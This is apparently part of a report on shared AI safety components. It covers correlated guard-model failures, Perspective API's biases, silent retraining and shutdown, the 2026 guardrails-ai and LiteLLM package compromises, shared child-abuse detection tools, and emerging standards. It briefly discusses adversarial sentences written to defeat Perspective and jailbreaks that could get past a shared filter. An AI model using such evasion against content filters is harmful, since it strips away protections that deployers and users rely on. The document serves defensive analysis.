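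Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that this undermines the usual way of judging independence. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, independence means that the checkers are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still retrain the same model. Choosing base models from different vendors helps only partly, since the vendors may have trained them on much of the same public text. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis for others to test, not as a measured result.

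*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares seven language models' replies to 6,000 prompts. At least one model replied harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did to only 18. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful replies and no model from another family did. A weakness inherited from a common origin would produce this pattern. But the Gemma models also share a developer and probably similar safety training, which could also explain it, and all seven were ordinary language models, not guard models.

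Retraining may remove some inherited weaknesses, which would fit the mixed results Bommasani and colleagues got for shared base models. How much a common base matters for guard models probably depends on how extensively each deployer retrains its model and how much its training data differs from other deployers' data.

A deployer can get more independence by adding a different kind of check. Ghanem points out that, in the cases they cover, fixed rules and formal proofs don't have a trained model's blind spots. If a bank's guard model fails to recognise a fraudulent request, a second guard model from the same family may fail too, but a rule that blocks transfers above a set amount to new recipients will still work however the customer words the request.

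### Which figures can be compared with 0.33

A correlation can be compared with the threshold only if the researchers tested both components on the same cases and counted all of them, including those that only one component got wrong. The table shows whether each of the main figures above meets these conditions.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Comparable with 0.33? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | About 0.02 on average | Correlation between two programs' failures | Yes |
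| Ron and colleagues | 1 for 121 of 210 pairs | Correlation between two programs' failures | Yes |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | At least 0.35 on average | Correlation between two models' harmful replies | Yes |
| Nogueira and colleagues | 44% | Share of the possible gain from voting | No |
| Kim and colleagues | 42% and 60% | Agreement when both models are wrong | No |
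| Tieman and Markou | −0.216 | Link between different writing and shared errors | No |
| Jo and colleagues | Near or below zero in some cases | Correlation left after allowing for difficulty | No |

The 0.35 follows from the published counts. The seven models gave 1,535 harmful replies to only 509 of the 6,000 prompts, or about three per prompt. Even if these replies were spread as evenly as the counts allow, two models picked at random would both fail on about 1.4% of all the prompts. If the models failed independently, the figure would be 0.13%.

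The three comparable figures don't settle the question for filters. They range from almost no correlation to identical failures, and none comes from a guard model. The threshold also depends on the miss rates. If the shared component still makes 40% as many errors as the in-house ones, the threshold rises to about 0.4 when failures are rare. The 0.35 figure for those seven models is a minimum, so the true value could be above or below that threshold.

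Deployers could measure the correlation between their filters' misses themselves. Suppose two banks run the same 1,000 harmful messages through their in-house filters, and each filter misses 100. If the misses are independent, about 10 messages will get past both. If 40 get past both, the correlation is 0.33, and a shared filter that misses 40 would do about as well as the in-house filters at preventing failures that hit many banks at once. The banks would only have to compare lists of missed messages, so neither would need to reveal how its filter works.

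## Records of shared components in use: Perspective API and the 2026 package compromises

Tests and experiments measure a filter at one moment, so they can't show what happens when many organisations depend on it for years while its provider retrains it, publishes some of its mistakes and finally closes it. The longest public record of such dependence is that of Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic a comment is, offered since 2017 by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Shared software packages expose their users to a different danger. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two packages that AI developers use.

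### What Perspective scored and why it spread

A website sends Perspective a comment and receives a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. The service also returns scores for narrower attributes, such as threats, insults and attacks on someone's identity. Each user of the service chooses an operating threshold, usually between 0.5 and 0.7 (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, *Toxic Bias*, 2024).

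*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for Perspective's success. It launched in the year that Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, when platforms had more comments than people could check. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. Google's reputation and early adoption by the New York Times also helped. At its peak, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day.

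Researchers soon also needed Perspective to compare new results with earlier ones, because two widely used tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and Stanford's HELM, relied on its scores. Perspective's popularity is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and sorted them by hand.

| Role of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
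| A system to compare with other detection models | 83 |
| A tool for grading or attacking language models | 61 |
| A tool for measuring online discussion | 50 |
| A filter for language models' training data | 29 |
| The subject of a critique | 18 |

### Use beyond its purpose

In 140 of these papers, researchers used Perspective as a measuring tool, so its mistakes could affect the findings. Some used its toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without saying that these are different things. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective's scores with people's judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was at most 33 at any threshold.

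*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) reports that Perspective gave "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" a toxicity score of 0.36 and "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" a score of 0.67. A website that blocked comments scoring above 0.5 would publish the first and block the second. The researchers wrote most of their 250 sentences to defeat Perspective, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate speech test, Perspective scored 48, close to the 52 of the general-purpose model GPT-3.

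This resembles the misuse of cryptographic libraries but is harder to detect automatically. A program can find every call that uses the ECB encryption mode, but it can't easily identify when a political scientist is using a toxicity filter to measure incivility.

Jigsaw made the confusion more likely. Its public definition of toxicity has two parts, rudeness and driving people away, but its instructions allowed annotators to label a comment toxic if only one applied. It also defined each narrower attribute in a single sentence and didn't explain how they related to toxicity. The link between toxicity and leaving is also doubtful. In an experiment cited by Hartmann and colleagues, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

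Users also had trouble interpreting the scores. Jigsaw calibrated them on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a far higher share than on most websites. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a comment is toxic on such a collection, the odds are 4 to 1. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, the odds for a comment with the same score are 4 × 2/98, or a probability of about 7.5%. A moderator who read 0.8 as "80% likely to be toxic" and treated such comments as toxic would be wrong about most of them.

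Jigsaw published advice on thresholds, and some researchers tested thresholds for particular tasks. Others picked a threshold such as 0.7 and often didn't report it. Two research teams could therefore score the same comments with Perspective and report different amounts of toxicity.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 85 English words, a limit that its published documentation didn't mention. An insult at the end of a long comment could therefore go undetected, and a study that used Perspective on long forum posts would measure only their openings.

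### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without letting users keep an earlier version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by having Perspective score old texts again. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them in a toxic way. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020.

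When Pozzobon and colleagues repeated this in February 2023, the number of openings scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% drop, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

Part of the drop probably comes from how the texts were selected. The collection has equal numbers of texts from four ranges of the old scores, although highly toxic text is rare on the web. Some texts would have scored high only because of errors in the old version, and almost any new version would score those lower. A website that rescored its ordinary comments might therefore have seen a smaller change. But even a 20% drop would matter to a site that had chosen its threshold carefully.

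The retraining also reordered HELM's toxicity ranking of 37 language models. HELM had been running for only about six months, but its ranking already mixed results from different versions of Perspective because it scored each model's output when the model was added. After Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the main toxicity measure changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd because the share of its outputs that Perspective classified as toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved.

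Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since people invent new slurs and the old version made mistakes, but the lack of notice caused harm. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but warned that it couldn't announce all of them, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the largest changes. Researchers who compared a new method's scores with older published scores could mistake a change in Perspective for an improvement in the method.

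Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it regularly. A deployer that uses any hosted filter can do the same. Suppose the filter flags 120 of 1,000 saved messages, then only 70 of the same 1,000 a month later. The provider has changed something. The deployer can have people check the 50 or more messages whose verdicts changed, then decide whether to move its threshold. Rescoring can't prevent the change, but it lets the deployer find out before its users complain.

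### Filtering the training data and grading the result

Google, DeepMind and others have used Perspective to remove toxic text from the training data for language models. Researchers have also used it to grade the finished models. Hartmann and colleagues argue that using one tool for both jobs hides its mistakes.

For example, Perspective gives text in African-American English higher toxicity scores than it deserves. A company that filters training data with Perspective will therefore remove too much of this text, and its model will learn less about how speakers of the dialect use language. If the company then uses Perspective to score the model's answers, this gap in knowledge will improve the score, because the model will rarely use the dialect. Speakers of the dialect would be much more likely to notice the gap if they tested the model.

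The same circularity affected detection models. Some researchers trained a new model on Perspective's scores, then tested it on benchmarks that Perspective had also labelled. A high score mainly shows that the new model reproduces Perspective's labels, including the wrong ones. Hartmann and colleagues infer these effects from the methods that papers describe, and haven't measured how large they are.

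A deployer can easily repeat this mistake with a guard model. If the deployer labels customers' messages with Llama Guard, trains an in-house filter on those labels and tests the filter against more of them, its output will seem to match Llama Guard's very well. To find out whether the filter is right, the deployer needs labels from people or another independent source.

### Bias against identity terms and German text

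In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Researchers later found that it also flagged too much harmless content by LGBTQ people, including slurs they had reclaimed, while missing some hatred against marginalised groups. These patterns suggest it relied too heavily on particular words. Outsiders could measure the bias but couldn't trace its cause, because Jigsaw hadn't documented who labelled the training data or how.

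Perspective's scores also varied by language. It scored an English insult 0.97 but the same insult in Hindi only 0.10. Its scores for German were too high rather than too low. Nogara and colleagues examined about 2.7 million tweets from European countries and found a median toxicity score of 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, compared with 0.023 elsewhere.

To test whether people are simply ruder in German, the researchers translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The median score was 0.132 for the originals and 0.012 for the translations. Translating Italian tweets in the same way made almost no difference to their scores, which suggests that the drop did not come from machine translation softening the language. German summaries of Wikipedia pages, which give writers little reason to be rude, also scored higher than English ones.

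A few values, identical to eight decimal places, also made up more than 10% of all the German scores. This points to a fault inside the model, but the researchers couldn't find which words or characters triggered it.

On average, a website that used Perspective to remove toxic tweets would have removed about four times as many tweets in German as in their English translations. A higher threshold for German could reduce the number, but it would also let through more of the truly toxic tweets. Because many sites used Perspective, all of them could reject a person's harmless comment if Perspective misjudged it.

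### What Perspective did well

Few alternatives to Perspective performed better. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on a representative sample of tweets in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still outperformed models that academics had built for the purpose. Nogara and colleagues describe a team that trained its own classifier for toxic German messages on Telegram. Its F1 score was only slightly higher than Perspective's, at 54.75 compared with 53.50, even though German was one of Perspective's weak points.

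Jigsaw was also more open than most of its competitors. It published technical descriptions, training data and its own findings about bias, then held a public competition to reduce it. Because Jigsaw charged nothing, small websites and universities could check millions of comments they would otherwise have left unread.

Jigsaw's openness makes Perspective's record look worse. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, while there is no comparable evidence about its closed competitors. They also focused on its known problems, so their account may underrate the uses for which it worked well.

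### The closure

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users after February 2026 and isn't offering direct help with moving to another service.

A website that moves from Perspective to another filter will need a new threshold. Until the end of December, it can choose one by running both filters on the same comments. After that, it will have only the Perspective scores it saved. Researchers will permanently lose the ability to repeat studies that used Perspective or check their scores.

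Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 collections. This archive will help people compare new filters with Perspective, but it can't score new comments. They have asked Jigsaw to release its models and the instructions it gave to annotators. Other shared projects have survived after their founders left. For example, Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, began at Meta and moved to MLCommons in 2022.

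Replacements may also share some of Perspective's faults. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published for its competitions. According to its documentation, it treats swearing as toxic whatever the author's intention. It covers only seven languages. A site that moves from Perspective to Detoxify gets a copy that nobody else can switch off, but may keep blocking many of the same harmless comments.

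### A malicious release of guardrails-ai

Perspective ran on Google's computers, but deployers download a shared package and run it on their own machines, so anyone who can publish a new version can run code on the machines of everyone who installs it. The package guardrails-ai, which developers use to check the inputs and outputs of AI models, was compromised in this way in 2026.

At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software packages. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI then blocked downloads of the package, according to OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. Only people who installed that version that day were at risk.

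The company behind the package told users to return to version 0.10.0. Those who had installed the malicious version also had to treat the computer as compromised and replace every password and access key accessible from it. Two days after the attack, the company cancelled all keys for two of its online services.

Nobody has published the number of people affected. The company saw no requests from the malicious version to its own servers and no sign that user data had left through its systems. This is only weak evidence that no data was stolen, because malicious code on a customer's computer could send data directly to the attacker.

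### How far the LiteLLM compromise reached

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to AI models from different companies and can run guardrails on them. Programmers install it about 15 to 20 million times a week. A gateway is an attractive target because it often holds the keys to all the models and services a company uses.

The attack started with a different shared tool, Trivy, which checks software for security flaws. Attackers compromised it on 19 March 2026 (Datadog Security Labs, *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI*, 2026). LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically and always accepted its newest version. The company's chief executive and chief technology officer explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the compromised scanner probably exposed the passwords LiteLLM used to publish its releases.

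The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second followed 13 minutes later. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, about half of it before anyone reported the problem. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI runs the site and blocked the malicious versions.

Estimates of the number affected differ even more. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996, but only for the first 46 minutes. In August, Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* linked 433,909 files that the attackers had stolen to 2,488 corporate domains and attributed the thefts to LiteLLM.

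This attribution was mostly wrong. SOCRadar (2026) found that 95% of the organisations in the data had appeared there before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. SecurityWeek had reported that the LiteLLM attack affected more than 2,500 organisations, but two days later it corrected the cause to Trivy. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) adds that a similar total from another security company was not a count of victims.

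| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 119,000 | PyPI | Downloads of the malicious versions before the block |
| 46,996 | FutureSearch | Downloads in the first 46 minutes |
| 2,488 | Hudson Rock | Corporate domains in stolen files, mostly from the earlier Trivy attack |
| About 125 | Calculated from SOCRadar | Organisations that first appear in the files after the LiteLLM attack began |

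PyPI's download count is the best measure of how far the malicious versions spread, but it doesn't give the number of victims, because one company's automated systems can download a package many times in an hour and one of the two versions stole data only if a particular part of LiteLLM ran. The figure of 125 isn't a reliable total either. Some organisations that Trivy had already exposed may have installed LiteLLM too, and many of the stolen files contain nothing that identifies their owner, according to GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026).

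Many of those exposed had not chosen LiteLLM themselves, because it is often installed as part of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. The rest used pinning, which here means naming an exact safe version or excluding the newest ones. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image also pinned its components, so people using that image were not affected, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

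LiteLLM's developers replaced their own passwords, brought in outside investigators and released a clean version on 30 March. Users also had to replace any stolen keys because, as with Heartbleed, installing the corrected software did not invalidate them. On 27 March, before the clean version came out, the attackers also published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for phone services.

These repairs didn't prevent a second compromise. In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing an administrative key. The team deleted the file within about three hours but didn't cancel the key, and in October an attacker used it to reach the company's release system. On 21 October that system built and signed a malicious version, 1.107.0, which PyPI blocked in under two hours. LiteLLM had started signing some releases after the March attack so that users could verify where they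 came from. Checking the origin of 1.107.0 wouldn't have protected users, because it came from LiteLLM's own system.

PyPI recommends that developers wait a few days before installing any new release. A three-day delay would have protected users from the malicious versions of both packages, since PyPI blocked each of them within hours. The delay also holds back urgent security fixes, though some update tools exempt them. Waiting works only if someone else examines the release first. FutureSearch reports that people noticed the March attack because a mistake in the malicious code overloaded infected computers. Without that mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for more than three days.

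### Five ways a shared component fails its users

The problems with Perspective and the two packages fall into five groups. An in-house component would have avoided some of them but made others harder to discover.

| Failure | Example | Would an in-house component avoid it? | Would it hide it from outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Toxicity scores as a measure of incivility | Partly | Yes |
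| Unannounced change | Perspective's retraining | Mostly | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Perspective's closure | Mostly | Partly |
| Compromise | guardrails-ai and LiteLLM | Partly | Often |
| Bias | High scores for German text | No | Yes |

**Misuse.** A bank that builds a filter for its own chatbot knows what the filter is for, so it is less likely to confuse toxicity with something else. Another department can still make that mistake if it uses the filter for a different product. Staff can also choose a bad threshold, whether the bank built the model or not. Hartmann and colleagues could identify the misuse of Perspective because researchers had published their methods, but a bank has no reason to publish a similar account of its own mistakes.

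An in-house team decides when to retrain its filter and can test the new version first. This protects it from unannounced changes only if it controls every model the filter uses. Singapore's LionGuard 2 uses at least one model that its team doesn't control. A deployer can get much the same protection by keeping its own copy of a shared guard model.

However, a new version number doesn't show everything that has changed. In July 2026, two numbered releases of LiteLLM stopped some applications from reusing work a model had already done. The answers were still correct, but some customers' daily costs doubled or tripled. A deployer that moves to a new version has to check costs and delays as well as verdicts.

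**Withdrawal.** Google can't close a filter that a bank owns, but the bank may abandon it when the budget shrinks or the people who understand it leave, and outsiders might never hear why. Downloaded weights also keep working after their developer stops supporting them, but the deployer must then find new weaknesses and retrain the model without the developer's help.

A deployer that writes its own code avoids attacks on the package it would otherwise have used. On the day of the guardrails-ai attack, another group of malicious releases included a package from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM avoided that attack because it used its own code to contact Mistral's models. That code still relied on a shared package for sending web requests, and a team that trains an in-house filter normally installs many shared packages.

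A private package also has no users outside the company to report problems, whereas PyPI received 13 user reports about the malicious LiteLLM releases. A custom guardrail doesn't make the software around it safe, either. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that if a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway could copy access keys into its logs, where other staff might see them.

Building a filter in-house does not by itself remove bias. A team that trains on public comments can inherit the judgements of the people who labelled them, and its own annotators may make similar mistakes. Better local data can help, as it did for Singlish in Singapore. But outsiders found Perspective's errors by sending it millions of texts. They can't do that with a bank's private filter, and the customers it wrongly blocks see only their own refusals.

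A deployer can do some of this testing itself. It can run HateCheck, a public set of 29 tests that Piedras and colleagues describe, to see how a filter handles different kinds of hateful and harmless language. It can also translate harmless messages into each language its customers use and compare the scores, as Nogara and colleagues did. If Perspective's users had done this with German, they could have found the problem without knowing how the model worked.

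## What AI companies and standards bodies share and what they keep

Perspective, guardrails-ai and LiteLLM each depended on a single company. Since 2025, AI companies have also started to pool safety tools and plan common standards. Most of the evidence for this comes from company announcements, legislation and the press. These sources show what an organisation has published or promised, but not whether it works, and they reveal little about what the organisation keeps private.

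### Software for human reviewers

ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 to develop free safety tools. Some of its software comes from companies that built it for themselves. According to *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025), the chat service Discord donated Osprey, a tool for investigating incidents, and ROOST acquired Coop, a tool for reviewing content, from the company Cove.

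After a filter flags an item, Coop queues it for a human reviewer, enforces and records the decision, and handles any appeal. If the item shows child abuse, Coop can also report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that collects such reports. Two companies can use Coop without agreeing on what to remove. Like the guardrail code that acts on a guard model's output, Coop does much the same job for every company and doesn't need to change with every new jailbreak.

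François lists what ROOST released in its first year, but doesn't say how many users the releases had or estimate how much harm they prevented. ROOST's priorities for 2026 included adoption of Osprey.

### Matching known illegal images

For many years, websites have shared one kind of filter, which finds copies of known images of child sexual abuse by comparing short fingerprints, or hashes. It uses perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone resizes or compresses a picture. An ordinary hash function such as SHA-2 would miss these altered copies, because changing a single pixel changes the whole fingerprint.

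The best-known perceptual hash is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009. Facebook's PDQ, published in 2019, turns each picture into 256 bits. A website compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, and a difference of 31 or fewer usually counts as a match.

NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation keep lists of hashes of images that people have examined. A website can check every upload against such a list without storing any of the images.

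A filter for sexual images of children is probably the easiest to share because deployers agree on what to block. Sexual images of real children are illegal almost everywhere, so a bank, a dating app and a gaming forum all want to block the same pictures. Laws differ more on drawings and AI-generated images that show no real child, but a list can leave out disputed cases.

An ordinary company also can't collect examples to build its own filter, because possessing these images is a crime in the United States and many other countries.

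An error in a shared list can still affect every website that relies on it. An image missing from the list will get past all of them, and a wrong entry will block a harmless picture on all of them. But the organisation that keeps the list can correct either mistake by adding or removing one entry, which is much easier than retraining a guard model.

### A classifier for new images

Hash matching can't detect an image that nobody has examined before, including one just made with AI. To find such images, websites need a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse. OpenAI announced one on 16 November 2026 and offered it free to organisations whose applications it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Coop can do both and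 connects to the classifier.

Reviewers are necessary because images of abuse are rare on most websites. Suppose a website receives a million images a day, ten of which show abuse. If a classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000, reviewers will receive about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine real cases.

OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how it built and tested the classifier. According to ROOST, this is the first for a classifier of this kind. It reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and notes that OpenAI hadn't tested the classifier on video. A website can use this information to decide how many reviewers it needs and where to look for misses. But the results are OpenAI's own, and OpenAI calls for shared, independent tests in the model card. ROOST has begun research on the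 accuracy of such tools.

The classifier is less open than Coop, which each organisation runs on its own computers. OpenAI decides who may use the classifier, so it could withdraw access, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective.

It will also be hard to tell how much the classifier helps. ROOST points out that when more organisations have detection tools, the number of reports may rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

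### What the companies keep

In March 2026 OpenAI published six policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Two outside groups, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on them. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says the policies are a starting point and don't reflect the full extent of the company's internal policies or safeguards.

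OpenAI says deployers should extend the policies because each product has its own users and risks, but it doesn't explain why it keeps the rest private. Some of its internal rules may make sense only for its own products. Publishing detailed rules could also help people write messages that barely pass the filter.

The published model also differs from the one OpenAI uses. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents gpt-oss-safeguard as a core component of OpenAI's safety system, but OpenAI's internal tool did better in the company's tests. Other deployers therefore get a useful but somewhat weaker tool.

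Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ depend on Claude's internal states, so other companies can share them only by using Claude.

These examples suggest that companies are more willing to share general-purpose tools and basic policies than their detailed rules or the filters closest to their models. But most of the examples come from OpenAI, and a company that shares nothing has no reason to announce it.

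### Standards for tests and standards for components

A standard can specify a component or a way to test one. NIST's standard for AES specifies every step of the cipher. AILuminate is a test, so two companies can use it without having any software in common.

Companies that share only a test and build their own filters avoid having the same bug in every filter. But the test can still make their filters more alike, because developers tend to fix the failures it measures. If the test contains no messages in a certain dialect, many of the filters may do badly on that dialect and still pass.

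NIST takes a different approach to AI than to ciphers. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks, but doesn't specify a filter.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, mostly prescribes outcomes and processes. For example, it requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup systems as one way to make them robust. The European Commission has asked for more detailed standards from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed their original 2025 deadline. Once the Commission has accepted such a "harmonised" standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may use another method if it can show that the method complies.

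A separate EU code of practice from July 2025 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It lists input and output filters as examples of safety measures but leaves the choice of measures to the developer.

American standards bodies have also begun work on standards for the most capable models. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to help write a framework for managing risks such as AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks.

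Standards bodies may be right not to choose a filter yet. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) found significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should be responsible. Developers may replace a guard model within months, so a standard that named one could soon require deployers to use an outdated filter. Standards bodies can also be slow to withdraw a flawed mechanism, as NIST was with the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

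### A joint standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the most advanced models. He based the proposal on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, member-funded non-profit that operates under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

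Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal oversight at first. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in late September that the companies would go ahead without the government. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

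*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, describes the plan in more detail. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify independent auditors and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, though some members of the group thought it had too few resources.

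SAFA would therefore standardise tests and audits, not filters. The table compares it with the other documents and plans.

| Document or plan | What it covers | Does it prescribe a component? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AES standard | Every step of one cipher | Yes |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | How to identify, measure and manage risks | No |
| EU AI Act | Outcomes such as robustness, and processes for achieving them | No |
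| EU code of practice | Risk management, with filters among the examples | No |
| Standard announced by ANSI | Risk management for the most capable models | Not as announced |
| SAFA | Tests, incident reports and auditors | Not as reported |

Certified auditors can miss a serious flaw, as the laboratories that approved Infineon's library did. The value of SAFA's approval would depend on what its auditors are allowed to examine and whether outsiders can check their results. SAFA's enforcement powers were also undecided in September.

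*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House body called the SI Force had given developers of frontier models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The companies may therefore have to choose auditors before SAFA has certified any.

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced AI, with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. If one passes, the regulator could take over much of the work planned for SAFA, or give SAFA the federal oversight its founders originally wanted.

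### The antitrust bill

Competition law could discourage AI companies from working together on safety. If rivals agree to delay a model, for example, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on competition. On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect some of this cooperation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) emphasises foreign companies that copy American models by collecting their answers, but the bill is broader.

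The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers risks that include help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control. Companies could exchange information or "assistance" about these risks, and the bill defines assistance to include software. Two developers could therefore share a filter for biological weapons under the exemption, but probably not one for hate speech or financial advice.

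The exemption applies only if safety is almost the sole purpose of the cooperation, and a company that relies on it in court must prove that it qualifies. Anyone who receives information or software must have controls to limit its use for other purposes. The bill does not protect price-fixing or boycotts carried out through such exchanges. Companies that want to agree on a delay must first notify the Justice Department in writing.

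The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop cooperation that is likely to increase the covered risks overall. This might apply if every developer adopted the same filter for biological weapons, since the government could argue that one successful jailbreak would work everywhere. The bill doesn't mention this case, and the argument is weak if an attacker needs to get past only one service's filter.

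Most of the sharing described above probably doesn't need an exemption. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard without an agreement with a competitor. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Google nevertheless endorsed the bill.

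AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its introduction. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that the bill's supporters had also tried to put an exemption in defense legislation. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough or companies needed special protection.

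### Who wants more sharing and who objects

The most practical argument for sharing safety tools is that small deployers can't afford to build them all themselves. François and colleagues note that developers who use open models often have to add their own filters, while most closed models come with some built in. They also found that many tools duplicate each other or don't work together, which makes safety more expensive.

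ROOST makes a similar argument about child protection. A few companies send the vast majority of reports to hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. ROOST blames a lack of affordable tools, and warns that stricter laws without better tools could leave only the largest companies able to comply. The figures alone don't prove that a lack of tools is the cause, since some small providers may have little to report and others may not be looking.

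Sharing also lets outsiders find mistakes, as they did with Perspective. ROOST goes further and argues that closed systems concentrate risk, but an open filter that thousands of websites use does too. Openness makes flaws easier to find, including for people who will exploit them.

Companies that support shared tools don't always support shared rules. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others formed the Open Secure AI Alliance and promised to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the White House's plan for a public-private regulator, as 李 reports. A company can stop using a shared tool but may be unable to ignore a common rule.

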